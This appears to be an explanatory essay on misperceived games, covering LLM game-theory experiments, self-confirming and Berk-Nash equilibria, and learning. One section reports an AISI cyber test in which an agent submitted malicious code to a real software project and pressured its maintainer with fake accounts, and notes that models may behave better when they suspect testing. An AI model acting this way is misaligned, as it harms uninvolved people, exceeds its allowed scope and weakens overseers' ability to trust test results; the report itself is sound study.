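#### A misreading that would fit

At the two smallest scales, where no penalty is above 1, all five models cooperated more when instructed to be selfish than when instructed to be cooperative. At the larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more under the cooperative instruction, as expected, and the instruction made almost no difference for GPT. Qwen and Grok still cooperated more under the selfish instruction. Qwen's cooperation rate was 91 points higher under that instruction at the two smallest scales and 68 points higher at the rest.

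One possible explanation is that these models sometimes treat the penalties as rewards. A player who wants high numbers would also see a prisoner's dilemma in this table, but with the options swapped. B would be better whatever the other copy did (10 rather than 6, or 2 rather than 0), yet both copies would do better if they both chose A than if they both chose B. If a model had this private game and followed the selfish instruction, it would choose B, which the researchers count as cooperating.

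An earlier experiment by many of the same researchers gives this idea some support. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) suspected that Claude 3.5 Haiku was maximising its penalties when the prompt was in Vietnamese and the numbers were small. In the 2026 experiment, the Arabic and Chinese prompts made this mistake easy to make, because they listed penalties but told the model to maximise its reward.

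That slip in two of the five languages can't explain Qwen's results. If the instruction had its full opposite effect in Arabic and Chinese and no effect in the other three languages, the average difference would be 40 points, well short of Qwen's 68 or 91. The slip also can't explain why Claude and Gemini changed direction, since the wording was the same at every scale.

Han and colleagues do not establish the cause. They suggest that models may handle decimals differently because small fractions are rare as payoffs, that the companies' training may have shaped how the models respond to the instruction, or that the models may have learned a distorted version of how people react to stakes. They also note that the interrogation story and the instruction stay the same when the penalties shrink, so they may influence the models' choices more.

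An easy check is to ask fresh copies of the model, in the same setting, whether they would rather receive a penalty of 0.02 or 0.1. A model that picks 0.1 has probably misread the game. If it picks 0.02 but still reverses the instruction during play, something else must explain the reversal.

Habit also affected play over the ten rounds. In all five models, a copy's own previous move influenced its next choice more than the other copy's previous move did. An early choice could therefore persist through much of the game, whatever the reason for it.

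### The same game in another language

In their earlier experiment, Huynh and colleagues found a gap of up to 29 percentage points between cooperation in English and in Vietnamese. They used a public goods game in which each of three players either contributes 10 to a pool or keeps it. The researchers multiply the pool by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and divide it equally. At a factor of 2.0, a contribution of 10 returns only 6.67 to the player who made it, so each player does better by keeping the money. But if all three contribute, each gains 10.

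The players were copies of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Mistral Large, all models from 2024. The difference in contribution rates between the two languages was largest for GPT-4o when the prompt told the copies to be cooperative. When the prompt told them to be selfish, all three models contributed at most about 2 per cent of the time in both languages, which left almost no room for a difference.

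The figure deserves little weight as a general estimate. The plan was to run each combination of settings ten times, but some of the paper's averages come from six or eight runs. According to the conclusion, every model cooperated more in English, but the results section describes Mistral's cooperation rates as virtually identical in the two languages. In a separate analysis of prisoner's dilemma games, the main text groups Vietnamese with the languages that favoured constant defection, but according to the appendix, Vietnamese prompts produced the most unconditional cooperation.

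Huynh and colleagues suggest that the language of a prompt may bring out cultural norms found in the training text. Han and colleagues are more cautious in the later experiment. Because of the faulty goal sentences, they treat their five languages as five different prompts and don't attribute the differences to culture. Someone who reads both languages should check that the two prompts describe the same game before anyone looks for a cultural explanation.

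### Realistic stories and bare payoffs

Models often have to work out the game from a description, without a payoff table. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 such descriptions, based on a catalogue of risks from AI. In one, a defence minister and a rival must each choose between accepting limits on autonomous weapons and speeding up their development. The text makes clear that the best outcome for the minister is to speed up while the rival accepts limits, and the worst is the reverse, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

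GPT-5.1 both wrote and checked the stories, so the intended games partly reflect one model's interpretation of them. Two people also read 30 of the stories and named the game in each without seeing any numbers. They agreed with each other on 26, which suggests that most of the stories convey a recognisable game, though 30 is a small sample.

Each model played against a copy of itself. Across all the games, the two copies reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61 per cent of the time. In the prisoner's dilemmas the average was 47 per cent, with a range from 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

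When the researchers then removed the stories and showed only the payoffs of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, the models defected 91 per cent of the time on average. Anyone who tested models only on payoff tables would expect far less cooperation than the stories produced.

The models may have read the stories correctly despite this large difference. A model might correctly identify speeding up as best for the minister and still choose limits because of the danger to other people, who are in the story but not in the bare table. Its payoffs would then differ from the ones GPT-5.1 wrote down. A model may also choose limits because its training favours that answer whenever weapons come up.

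A version with both the story and the payoffs is more informative, because it keeps the people and the danger. Across the 14 models tested on both versions, adding payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma and chicken stories on average raised equilibrium play by 7.7 percentage points and lowered the share of outcomes with the best total payoff by 10.6 points. For the GPT-5 models and a few others, that share fell by 15 to 30 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and two others hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast moved in the opposite direction.

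The numbers may have corrected some models' view of the game, for instance if a model had mistaken the minister's problem for a stag hunt. They may also have made the prompt look like a textbook exercise, where the expected answer is the equilibrium. Asking fresh copies of each model to rank the four outcomes before and after the numbers appear would help separate these explanations. If the ranking stays the same but the choice changes, the model probably hasn't switched to a different private game.

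Another of Cobben and colleagues' tests gives clearer evidence of a habit. In their coordination games, two copies of a model have to choose the same option without communicating. With payoffs shown, they succeeded 85 per cent of the time, but their success rate fell by 10.5 percentage points when the options appeared in random order. Some of their success before the shuffling had come from both copies picking whichever option was listed first. The more advanced models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, lost only 3 to 6 points, so they relied less on the order.

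### What a model has worked out and what it does

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tried to distinguish mistaken views of a game from failures to act on correct ones by examining the internal workings of three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

In the simplest of their games, a model repeatedly chose A or B against an opponent with fixed habits, such as playing A 70 per cent of the time. The prompt contained the payoffs and every past move but not the opponent's habits. A model processes a prompt as long lists of numbers, and the researchers trained a simple statistical tool, called a probe, to estimate the opponent's habits from the numbers present just before the model chose. They also asked the model for its own estimate in words.

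Sobotka and colleagues call the probe's estimate the model's internal belief. They use "belief" as game theorists do, to mean an estimate of something hidden that matters for the choice, and they don't claim that a model believes things as a person does.

The internal estimates were more accurate than the stated ones in four of the five comparisons across the games. A model that describes the game badly may therefore still contain better information about it, so a wrong answer isn't enough to establish that its private game is wrong. Interviews with people have the same weakness.

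The researchers then calculated what each model would have earned by choosing the best response to its own internal estimate. In about 95 per cent of the games, that response would have done better than the model's actual choice. Llama covered only 34 per cent of the distance between random play and the best possible play. Acting on its internal estimate would have closed about 96 per cent of the remaining gap.

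This is good evidence that the model failed to act on available information, but weaker evidence about its hidden beliefs than it first appears. A simple count of the opponent's past moves comes close to describing its habits, and those moves were in the prompt. When the researchers trained a similar tool on the information in the prompt instead of the model's internal numbers, it did nearly as well on this question. The payoffs were also random numbers between 0 and 10, so the model had a dominant action in about half of the games, and no mistake about the opponent could justify choosing the other action.

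Part of the problem was that the models favored the letter A. When A was the best response to the internal estimate, the models often chose it with a probability above 0.9, but when B was best, they chose B with a much lower probability. Swapping the labels showed that the bias was toward the letter, not its position in the list.

Sobotka and colleagues also altered a model's internal numbers to make it act as if it faced a different opponent. In the A-or-B game, this moved its choices in the expected direction in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The information the probe found therefore influences the choice, but fairly weakly. The probe may also detect only part of the information the model uses.

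Better models may have a smaller gap between their estimates and their actions. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three. The researchers couldn't examine that model's internals, so the result is based on its answers and actions.

### Telling an agent about its opponent

A model in a hypergame also has to consider which game its opponent sees. In one of Sobotka and colleagues' tests, the model faced one of two possible opponents, each with a different payoff table, and had to work out which one from past moves. This requires finding the equilibrium for each table, estimating the opponent's habits, and matching those habits to one of the equilibria. The probes and the models' own answers were correct less than 65 per cent of the time, and sometimes barely more often than chance.

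The two larger models nevertheless chose the best response more often in this test than in easier ones, where the prompt described how each kind of opponent behaved. Accurate extra information about an opponent therefore doesn't necessarily help. The models may have ignored the opponent's identity and responded directly to the past moves.

*How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar question in GLEE, an online competition in which programs bargain over a sum, negotiate a sale, or try to persuade a buyer. The team's five agents combined fixed rules with decisions by Claude Sonnet 5 and played 298,357 games in 15 days of August 2026. In a later experiment, one version of an agent could use a summary of the situation and the opponent's behaviour so far, and another could not.

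In simulations, the summary changed the chosen strategy in 10.5 per cent of bargaining cases, 12.8 per cent of negotiations and 63.9 per cent of persuasion cases. The scores hardly moved. On a scale of 0 to 100, they fell by 0.09 in bargaining, rose by 0.23 in negotiation and stayed the same in persuasion. The live games gave these results:

| Game | Games with the summary | Games without it | Difference in percentile score | 95% interval |
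| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bargaining | 17 | 21 | +2.5 | −13.1 to +18.6 |
| Negotiation | 50 | 50 | +1.9 | −8.4 to +12.2 |
| Persuasion, original agents | 46 | 34 | −1.5 | −13.0 to +10.2 |
| Persuasion, revised agents | 93 | 101 | +7.3 | −0.4 to +15.0 |

Every interval includes zero, so the experiment doesn't show that the summary helped. The numbers are so small because only games against a particular kind of opponent, such as hard bargainers, counted. In the original persuasion agents, a new strategy could lead to the same message, which gave the opponent nothing new to react to. Zhang and colleagues revised the agents so that the summary could change the message or the purchase. That comparison is between two whole agents, so even a clear gain might have come from something other than the summary.

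The summary was passed to the rules that choose a strategy, not to Claude in a new prompt. The study therefore tests a complete agent and provides little evidence about how a language model represents the other side.

In 2025, Trencsenyi and colleagues built a hypergame's layers of belief into language-model agents that played a two-player guessing game. They reported that these agents could outperform an established economic model both at matching human guesses and at finding the best guess. These are different tasks, because the best guess is 0 and many people don't choose it. An agent may also match human guesses without working out what its opponent is thinking, because its training text describes the game and its usual results.

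### Correcting the mistake and replaying the episode

Researchers can test whether a mistaken view of the game led a language model to make a particular choice. They restore the conversation as it was before the choice, correct the supposed mistake, and let the model continue. Because a model's output varies from run to run, they have to do this many times, both with and without the correction. They couldn't run the same test on the pedestrian who missed the red light, because they can't return her to the kerb with her memory erased and tell her about the light.

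If the model chooses differently after being corrected, the mistake may have caused its earlier choice, but the correction may also have hinted at what the researcher wants. For example, telling a model that its target is a real person suggests that the researcher disapproves of an attack, so the model might attack less often only because of that hint. If the model accepts the correction and its choices don't change, the supposed mistake is a poor explanation for them.

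#### The test by the UK AI Security Institute

A security test in July 2026 led to a replay of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had given them access to the open internet and turned off some of their safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

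An obvious explanation is that Mythos 5 thought everything was part of the test. Its private game would then not include the maintainer as a person with interests of their own. The model's written reasoning gives this some support. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the model concluded that the site hosting the project was probably real. Even so, it appears to have decided that the developers were part of the test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that AISI was not yet sure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

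AISI published a further investigation, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on 23 October. AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. Telling the model this did not lower the attack rate. When AISI asked about such an attack separately, the model often said that it would be harmful.

This is strong evidence against the simple explanation that Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the maintainer wasn't real. The separate answers also make it likely that the model could recognise the harm. As in Sobotka and colleagues' games, a model could answer a question sensibly and then act as if the answer had no bearing on its choice.

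The replay does not rule out two kinds of mistake. The model may not have believed the correction, since a fictional test could easily include a sentence saying that someone is real. It may also have accepted that the maintainer was real but misunderstood the rules. Axios notes that AISI had not told the models to stay off the internet, so an agent might have assumed that anything that helped complete the task was allowed. Replays with a clear statement of which targets were permitted would test that explanation. If the attacks continued, a misunderstanding of the rules would also be a poor explanation.

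Anthropic's assessment in October called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and did not excuse it as a misunderstanding. AISI said that the design of its test had partly enabled the behaviour, according to The Record. Both can be true, because a badly designed test can give a model the opportunity to deceive people without forcing it to.

AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and more often said that they were being tested. They may have learned not to attack real people, or they may behave better when they suspect that someone is watching. A low attack rate in a test that the model recognises is therefore weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. Researchers can look for signs of suspicion in a model's written reasoning, but they will miss any suspicion that the model doesn't write down. Cobben and colleagues checked the written reasoning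 of ten models and found that fewer than 1 per cent of the samples showed a model recognising the test and changing its behaviour to pass.

Anthropic has reported four other incidents in which the models had a better reason to be mistaken. Anthropic says that in those tests the testers told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The testers had therefore given Claude a false private game themselves. Replaying those runs without the false statement would show how much of the behaviour depended on it.

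## Judging whether experience will correct a wrong view

Hunters, firms and governments have to learn from what happens to them, unlike a language model, which researchers can return to the moment before a mistake and give the correct information. But some wrong views survive any amount of experience. We can judge whether a view will survive by comparing what the player's private game predicts for the choices they actually make with what they can observe. If the two never disagree, the view is self-confirming, and more experience of the same kind won't correct it.

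Suppose both hunters misread the stag hunt as B did, and think that hunting hare alone yields 7 instead of 3. Both hunt hare, and each gets the 2 they expected. They know that hunting stag together would yield 6 each, but both think this wouldn't work because either of them would switch to hare for the 7. Since neither ever hunts hare alone, they never find out that it yields only 3, and each can go on getting 2 a day instead of 6 indefinitely.

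If only B has the wrong table, the first hunt can expose the mistake, because B gets 3 instead of 7. But if hare catches vary from day to day, B may blame the 3 on bad luck and wait for more evidence. Meanwhile, A keeps hunting stag and catches nothing. If A switches to hare before B is convinced, B gets the expected 2 from then on and sees no further evidence of the mistake.

### Views that experience never contradicts

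Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, described an equilibrium in which mistaken beliefs can last. Each player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. But the beliefs may be wrong about how the others would respond to a move that nobody makes.

The same two economists later gave a formal definition. In Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, σ stands for the strategies in use and *μ*ᵢ for player *i*'s belief about what the others would do at each point in the game. The strategies form a self-confirming equilibrium if two things hold for every player:

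- Each plan of action that the player uses is a best response to *μ*ᵢ.
- *μ*ᵢ is correct at every decision point that play reaches under σ.

A Nash equilibrium also requires correct beliefs at the points that play never reaches. A looser version of the definition lets people in the same role hold different beliefs, which suits a large group such as an electorate.

One of Fudenberg and Levine's examples is a government that chooses high or low inflation, after which the public's choices lead to high or low unemployment. Low unemployment is worth 2 to the government and low inflation is worth 1. Unemployment would in fact be low either way, so low inflation would bring the government 3. But the government believes that low inflation would cause high unemployment and leave it with 1. It keeps inflation high, gets the 2 it expected, and never sees what low inflation would do. (The paper gives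 the government's payoff as 1, but its own figures add up to 2.)

Agents who overrate an untried option tend to discover their mistake because it leads them to try the option, whereas underrating the option keeps them from trying it. In another example, a ruler takes one unit of the peasants' four-unit corn crop in peacetime and all four in wartime. An adviser compares the two and concludes that the high tax always brings in four times as much. If the ruler then makes the high tax permanent, the peasants eat their seed instead of planting it, revenue falls to zero, and the ruler discovers the mistake. The economist Robert Lucas warned of this kind of error, in which a relationship measured under one policy no longer holds under another.

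Fudenberg and Levine's analysis of laboratory games suggests that players lose more money through mistakes they don't notice than through choices they know will lose them money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. The responder knows how much money a rejection gives up, but a proposer who makes a poor offer usually doesn't know that another offer would have earned more. Proposers' unnoticed losses were three to five times as large as the losses responders knowingly accepted. In the centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to stop or let the total grow. The unnoticed losses of players who stopped too early were seven times as large as the losses of those who knowingly gave money away at the end.

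Players can sometimes correct a wrong view by reasoning about the other side's interests. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) point out that self-confirming equilibrium leaves out anything players already know about one another's payoffs. A government that asked why people would choose unemployment when prices were stable might see its mistake without having to change its policy first. This reasoning wouldn't help the two hunters, because they are wrong about the payoffs.

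The standard definition doesn't quite fit the hunters, since it assumes that players know the rules and the payoffs. An analyst can get around this by treating the unknown payoff as a move by nature about which the players hold a false belief. Subjective equilibrium, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced in 1993, fits more directly. A player needs only a view of how their surroundings respond to each of their own actions, and this view doesn't have to include other players. In equilibrium, each player does what is best according to their own view, and that view gives the right probabilities for whatever the player observes. The two hunters meet both conditions, because each correctly expects a return of 2 from hunting hare.

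### Settling for the least wrong model

A player can also keep a view despite evidence against it if they have nothing better to replace it with. Suppose a hunter has the correct payoff table and thinks every partner is either reliable, hunting stag 90 per cent of the time, or unreliable, hunting stag 10 per cent of the time. The actual partner hunts stag 45 per cent of the time, whatever the hunter does. Hunting stag would therefore earn the hunter 2.7 on average, and hunting hare 2.45.

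After 100 hunts the hunter has seen the partner choose stag 45 times and hare 55 times. Each hare multiplies the odds of "unreliable" against "reliable" by nine, and each stag divides them by nine. The ten extra hares multiply the odds by 9¹⁰, so a hunter who began with even odds now favors "unreliable" by about 3.5 billion to one. The hunter chooses hare with near-total confidence and loses a quarter of a point a day. The record is clearly a poor fit for a partner who hunts stag 10 per cent of the time, but it fits 90 per cent even less well, and the hunter considers no other rate.

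Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, built a general theory of such cases. Each player has a set of models of how results depend on actions, and the true one may not be in the set. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, players do what is best given their beliefs, and they believe only in the models that come closest to the truth. For a player without private information, the distance of model θ from the truth is

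*K*(θ) = Σₓ σ(*x*) Σᵧ *Q*(*y* | *x*) ln [*Q*(*y* | *x*) / *Q*_θ(*y* | *x*)]

Here σ(*x*) is how often the player takes action *x*, *Q*(*y* | *x*) is the true probability that *x* leads to result *y*, and *Q*_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability according to the model. The distance, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio of each result's true probability to its probability under the model, with results weighted by how often they really occur. It is 0 for a model that gets every probability right and grows as the model gives less weight to results that happen often. For the hunter, it is 0.41 for "unreliable" and 0.63 for "reliable".

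Because of the weight σ(*x*), only the actions a player takes count toward a model's distance. A model can be badly wrong about an untried action and still have a distance of 0, which is how self-confirming views arise in this theory. When every player's set includes the true model, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium if the evidence identifies a single set of probabilities, and a self-confirming equilibrium if several sets remain possible.

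Esponda and Pouzo prove that if players update by Bayes' rule and their behaviour settles down, it settles in a Berk-Nash equilibrium. It may never settle, because changing an action can change which model fits best. The theory requires every possible result to have a positive probability in at least one of the player's models. It therefore excludes a player who has never conceived of scissors. It also excludes a B who is absolutely certain that hunting hare alone yields 7, because a single catch of 3 would rule out that B's only model.

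An agent can try every action and still keep a wrong view. In Esponda and Pouzo's version of a well-known story, an instructor praises or criticises a student after one performance and then watches another. The two performances are independent, so the instructor's words have no effect. But a poor performance is usually followed by a better one, and a good performance by a worse one. If the instructor criticises every below-average performance and praises the rest, the next performance is on average 0.8 standard deviations better after criticism and 0.8 worse after praise. The instructor ignores this return to the average and concludes that criticism works and praise does harm. The instructor keeps using both praise and criticism, yet the evidence keeps supporting the mistake. This mistaken belief even leads the instructor to criticise some performances that were slightly above average.

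#### Lumping situations together

In Philippe Jehiel's analogy-based expectation equilibrium, from 2005, players simplify by grouping situations. A player knows how others behave on average across a group, expects that average behavior in every situation in the group, and does what is best given that expectation.

Suppose the partner who hunts stag 45 per cent of the time hunts it on 70 per cent of clear days and 20 per cent of foggy ones, and the two kinds of day are equally common. A hunter who doesn't distinguish between them expects the partner to hunt stag 45 per cent of the time, and so always hunts stag. This is the right choice on clear days, but on foggy days stag earns 1.2 on average when hare would earn 2.2. Because the overall forecast is correct and will stay correct, only someone who keeps a separate count for foggy days will notice the mistake.

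Analogy-based equilibrium is another special case of Berk-Nash equilibrium. The table compares what each theory allows players to get wrong.

| Equilibrium | What players may have wrong | What still has to be right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-confirming | How others would act at points that play never reaches | Beliefs about everything that happens in play |
| Subjective | Any part of the game, including who is in it | The probabilities of what the player observes |
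| Analogy-based | Differences between situations in the same group | The average for each group |
| Berk-Nash | Any part of the game, even if observations contradict it | Nothing, but no other model the player considers may fit better |

### What players learn by watching one another

Hypergame theorists have asked the related question of when differing private games stay the same from one meeting to the next. Their answer uses the strong equilibrium, in which everyone does what the others expected.

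*Preservation of Misperceptions* illustrates this with a couple who separately choose between a boxing match and a concert. He prefers boxing and she prefers music, but both would rather be together than apart. Suppose he thinks she has no interest in boxing, and she thinks he has none in music. He goes to the concert and she goes to the boxing match, so both find out that something is wrong. Suppose instead that he thinks boxing with him is her favourite evening, while she still thinks he has no interest in music. Both go to the boxing match and meet there, as they expected.

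They can repeat this evening indefinitely as long as information reaches them only if they look for it and neither is unhappy enough to look. A friend's remark would break the first condition, and a visible sulk would break the second. The paper adds that the couple may be better off not knowing, because the truth would give them something to argue about. In another of its examples, however, the true game has the structure of a stag hunt, and mistaken views keep both players at the outcome equivalent to hunting hare.

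The paper also proves that if players misjudge only one another's payoffs, every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium of the game without those mistakes. Such mistakes can therefore keep players in a poor equilibrium, but players can't stay, unsurprised, at an outcome that one of them would want to leave. This guarantee doesn't hold when players are wrong about their own payoffs.

#### Learning from moves

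When players do surprise one another, the surprise can improve their views. Gharesifard and Cortés (2010), in *Evolution of the perception about the opponent in hypergames*, studied a simple rule called swap learning. When an opponent moves from one outcome to another, the observer concludes that the opponent prefers the second. If the observer had believed the opponent preferred the first, it swaps the two outcomes in its picture of the opponent's ranking.

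Suppose A sees the true table but thinks B most wants to hunt hare alone. If A is hunting stag and sees B change from hare to stag, A learns that B prefers sharing the stag, and one swap corrects A's ranking of B's preferences. Gharesifard and Cortés prove that swap learning reduces the error in the observer's picture of a rational opponent. However, the new picture can be inconsistent about which outcomes are stable. A modified rule removes the inconsistency but is guaranteed to reduce the error only in some hypergames.

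In a later paper, *Learning of equilibria and misperceptions in hypergames with perfect observations*, Gharesifard and Cortés prove that repeated play reaches an equilibrium if all the players are rational and see every past action. This result is about actions, and the players' views can still be wrong when it applies. Once nobody moves, swap learning has no new moves to learn from. If both hunters start with hare and stay there, A never sees the move that would correct the ranking.

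The rule also assumes that opponents move for good reasons. In the experiment by Alempaki and colleagues, only about half of people's choices were best responses, and an observer who mistook every slip for a preference would introduce errors. Even a deliberate move reveals only the opponent's private game, which may not match their true interests. If the misinformed B leaves a shared stag to hunt hare, A learns that B thinks hare is better but would be wrong to conclude that it is.

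#### Learning from payoffs

*Adaptation Procedure in misinformation games* (Varsos, Papamichail and colleagues, 2025) studies players who learn from payoffs. In each round, everyone plays a strategy from a Nash equilibrium of their own payoff table. All the players then learn everyone's true payoffs for the outcome they reached, correct that cell in their tables, and choose again. The procedure ends when the players can learn nothing new from play. This always happens in a game with finitely many outcomes, because there are only finitely many cells to correct.

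The players may still have wrong tables at that point. In the misread stag hunt, B learns in the first round that it gets 3 for hunting hare alone. B's table still shows A getting 7 for doing the same, so B expects A to hunt hare and hunts hare too. B would correct that entry only after a round in which B hunts stag while A hunts hare, and B has no reason to hunt stag. B could correct it without such a round by inferring that if one hunter gets 3 for hunting hare alone, the other probably does too, but the procedure doesn't include such inferences.

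In Varsos and colleagues' main example, the true game is a form of chicken. On one possible path, the players reach an equilibrium of the true game while two of the four cells in one player's table and three of the four in the other's are still wrong. Settled and sensible play is therefore poor evidence that people understand their game.

Another of their examples shows optimism driving exploration. A player has infinitely many options with true payoffs of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, but overestimates each by 1. The first option pays 1 instead of the expected 2, so the player tries the second, expecting 1.5. It pays only 0.5, and every untried option still looks better than any already tried. The player therefore keeps trying new options and never returns to the first, which was the best. With only ten options, the same player would try all of them and then go back to the first.

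### When someone gains from the error

Whether a player sees contrary evidence can also depend on other players, who may supply or withhold it according to what they stand to gain. In the misread stag hunt, B's mistake hurts A, so A has good reason to explain it to B. In rock-paper-scissors, a player whose opponent has never heard of scissors benefits from keeping that move secret. If a single use is enough to teach the opponent, the informed player should save scissors for the round with the most at stake.

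Gharesifard and Cortés, in *Stealthy strategies for deception in hypergames with asymmetric information*, work out how far someone can go without giving such a secret away. In their model, a deceiver knows exactly how a second player, the mark, sees the game. The mark watches the deceiver's moves, assumes they are rational, and updates by swap learning. The deceiver wants the mark to stop considering a particular move. In a stealthy sequence, every step but the last fits what the mark already believes, so the mark learns nothing from it. The mark then learns something from the last step that rules out the unwanted move. Gharesifard and Cortés give exact conditions under which such a sequence exists, and a method guaranteed to find one if it does.

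So when the other side knows what the mark expects, a long run of unsurprising behaviour is weak evidence that the mark's view is right. Learning can also make a view worse, since the final step works only because the mark draws a reasonable conclusion from it.

Computer security uses the same idea legitimately. *Deceptive Labeling* (2020) models a network in which some machines are decoys and only the defender knows which. An attacker who wastes time on a decoy is acting on a mistaken private view of the game, and the defender benefits for as long as the mistake lasts. If the defender cut off every intruder as soon as they touched a decoy, attackers would soon learn which machines to avoid.

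### Signs that a view is stuck

No single observation proves that a view is beyond correction by ordinary experience, but several patterns make it likely:

- A player avoids an option because of what they think would happen, and nobody they know of has tried it. The government in the inflation example could defend its policy with years of accurate forecasts, all of them made under high inflation.
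- Surprises keep coming, and each gets a separate explanation. *Misspecified Bayesian Learning by Strategic Players* considers people who account for unexpected results by changing their beliefs about something else. An overconfident manager, for instance, may blame each disappointing quarter on the market.
- Confidence rises but forecasts don't improve. This is the position of the hunter who was sure at billions to one that the partner was unreliable.
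- Forecasts are right overall but miss in the same direction in some recognisable set of cases, such as foggy days.
- The people best placed to correct the view would lose by doing so.

A deliberate experiment is most useful for the first pattern, where the relevant evidence doesn't exist yet. The second and third require a new explanation, and repeating the same test with the old explanations won't provide one. The fourth may need only a closer look at existing records.

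### The case for deliberate experiments

In the example of the two hunters who have both misread the table, suppose A tries hunting stag once while B hunts hare as usual. A gets 0 instead of 2, as A's table predicts, while B gets 3 instead of the 7 in B's table. A loses by the experiment, but only B gets an unexpected payoff, so A learns something only by seeing what B brings home.

If they compare catches and both realise that hunting hare alone yields 3, they can agree to hunt stag and each gain 4 per day. If the trial has a probability *q* of leading to this and *n* hunts remain afterwards, A gives up 2 for an expected gain of 4*qn*, so the trial is worthwhile when *qn* is above one half. With ten hunts to go, a chance of just over one in twenty is enough. But A must be willing to doubt its own table to make the trial, since the table shows hare as the better choice whatever B does.

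Any loss from a trial is limited and comes early, while the benefit lasts as long as the game, so patience matters a great deal. Fudenberg and Levine simulated players who know one option that yields 0 on average and can try a new one that yields either 1 or −1. The last column below shows the share of time that players spent on the better option, with each period weighted nine-tenths as much as the one before.

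| New option's true average | What players first expect | Share of time on the better option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.97 |
| −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| −0.9 | 0.2 | 0.71 |

The first three rows show players who are too pessimistic about the new option. Those in the second row have more to gain than those in the first, but they expect so little from the new option that they never try it. When each period counted only half as much as the one before, players in the first two rows scored zero. The optimists in the last three rows always try the new option and eventually learn that it is worse.

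Even players who experiment can stop too soon. In the first row, the new option succeeds 60 per cent of the time, but under the simulation's rule a player whose first attempt fails returns to the old option for good. 40 per cent of players quit after that first failure, and about two-thirds in all eventually give up on the better option. The rule is optimal given what these players believe at the start. Someone who suspects that their starting belief is too pessimistic should set the number of trials in advance and complete them even if the first few go badly.

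The design of the trial matters as much as its length. The instructor who trusted in criticism had tried both praise and criticism many times, but always chose between them based on how well the student had done. If the instructor had tossed a coin instead, the average change in performance would have been zero after both. The instructor would then have stopped crediting criticism for improvements, even without understanding why performances return to the average.

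A trial can also be too small to correct a wrong view. In another of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, two countries compete for a foreign investor, and an international agency advises both. A unit of investment produces a total benefit of 3 if the country grants the investor a monopoly and 4 if it requires competition. If only one country requires competition, the investor puts everything into the other, and the first gets nothing. An agency that has seen only such one-country trials will conclude that monopolies are essential. But if both countries required competition, the investor would stay in both and each would produce 4. Similarly, a person who tries hunting stag alone learns that this fails, but not whether hunting stag together would succeed.

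Programs can run many low-stakes trials without the reluctance a person might feel. *Dynamic Hypergame for Task Assignment in Multi-platform Mobile Crowdsensing Under Incomplete Information* (2026) describes rival platforms that pay phone owners to collect data, such as noise levels or photographs. Each platform estimates its rivals' preferences and updates the estimate after every round. It chooses offers with a rule that favors those that have worked well so far and those it has rarely tried, so a few bad results don't rule out an offer permanently. In simulations the method completed at least 41 per cent more tasks than the alternatives. A failed offer does a platform little harm, but a driver who tests whether a pedestrian will stop risks hitting them.

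## Searching for accidents caused by what one party cannot see

A single error in road traffic can kill someone, so researchers look for dangerous mismatches between road users' views in advance rather than relying on trial and error. Traffic suits this search because the mismatches often have a physical cause, such as a van or bus blocking someone's line of sight. An analyst who knows where all the vehicles are can work out which road users are missing from each person's private game.

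Suppose a driver is waiting to turn left across the oncoming lane. A van hides an approaching car from the turning driver, but the approaching driver can see the front of the turning car past the van. Each driver gets 1 for passing, 0 for slowing or waiting, and −100 for a crash. In each pair of payoffs, the turning driver's comes first.

| | Oncoming driver proceeds | Oncoming driver slows |
| --- | --- | --- |
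| Turner goes | −100, −100 | 1, 0 |
| Turner waits | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The turner sees an empty road, so the turner's private game has only one player, and going is worth 1. The oncoming driver has the correct payoff table but assumes that the turner has it too. This table has two equilibria without randomisation, and in each, one driver passes while the other gives way. Since the oncoming driver has the right of way, they expect the turner to wait and proceed themselves. Each driver makes the best choice in their own private game, and the cars crash.

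If *q* is the chance that the turner can't see the oncoming car and therefore goes, proceeding is worth (1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 1 − 101*q* to the oncoming driver. Slowing is worth 0, so slowing is better once *q* exceeds 1/101, or about 1 per cent. If a crash were worth −1,000 instead of −100, the threshold would be about 0.1 per cent.

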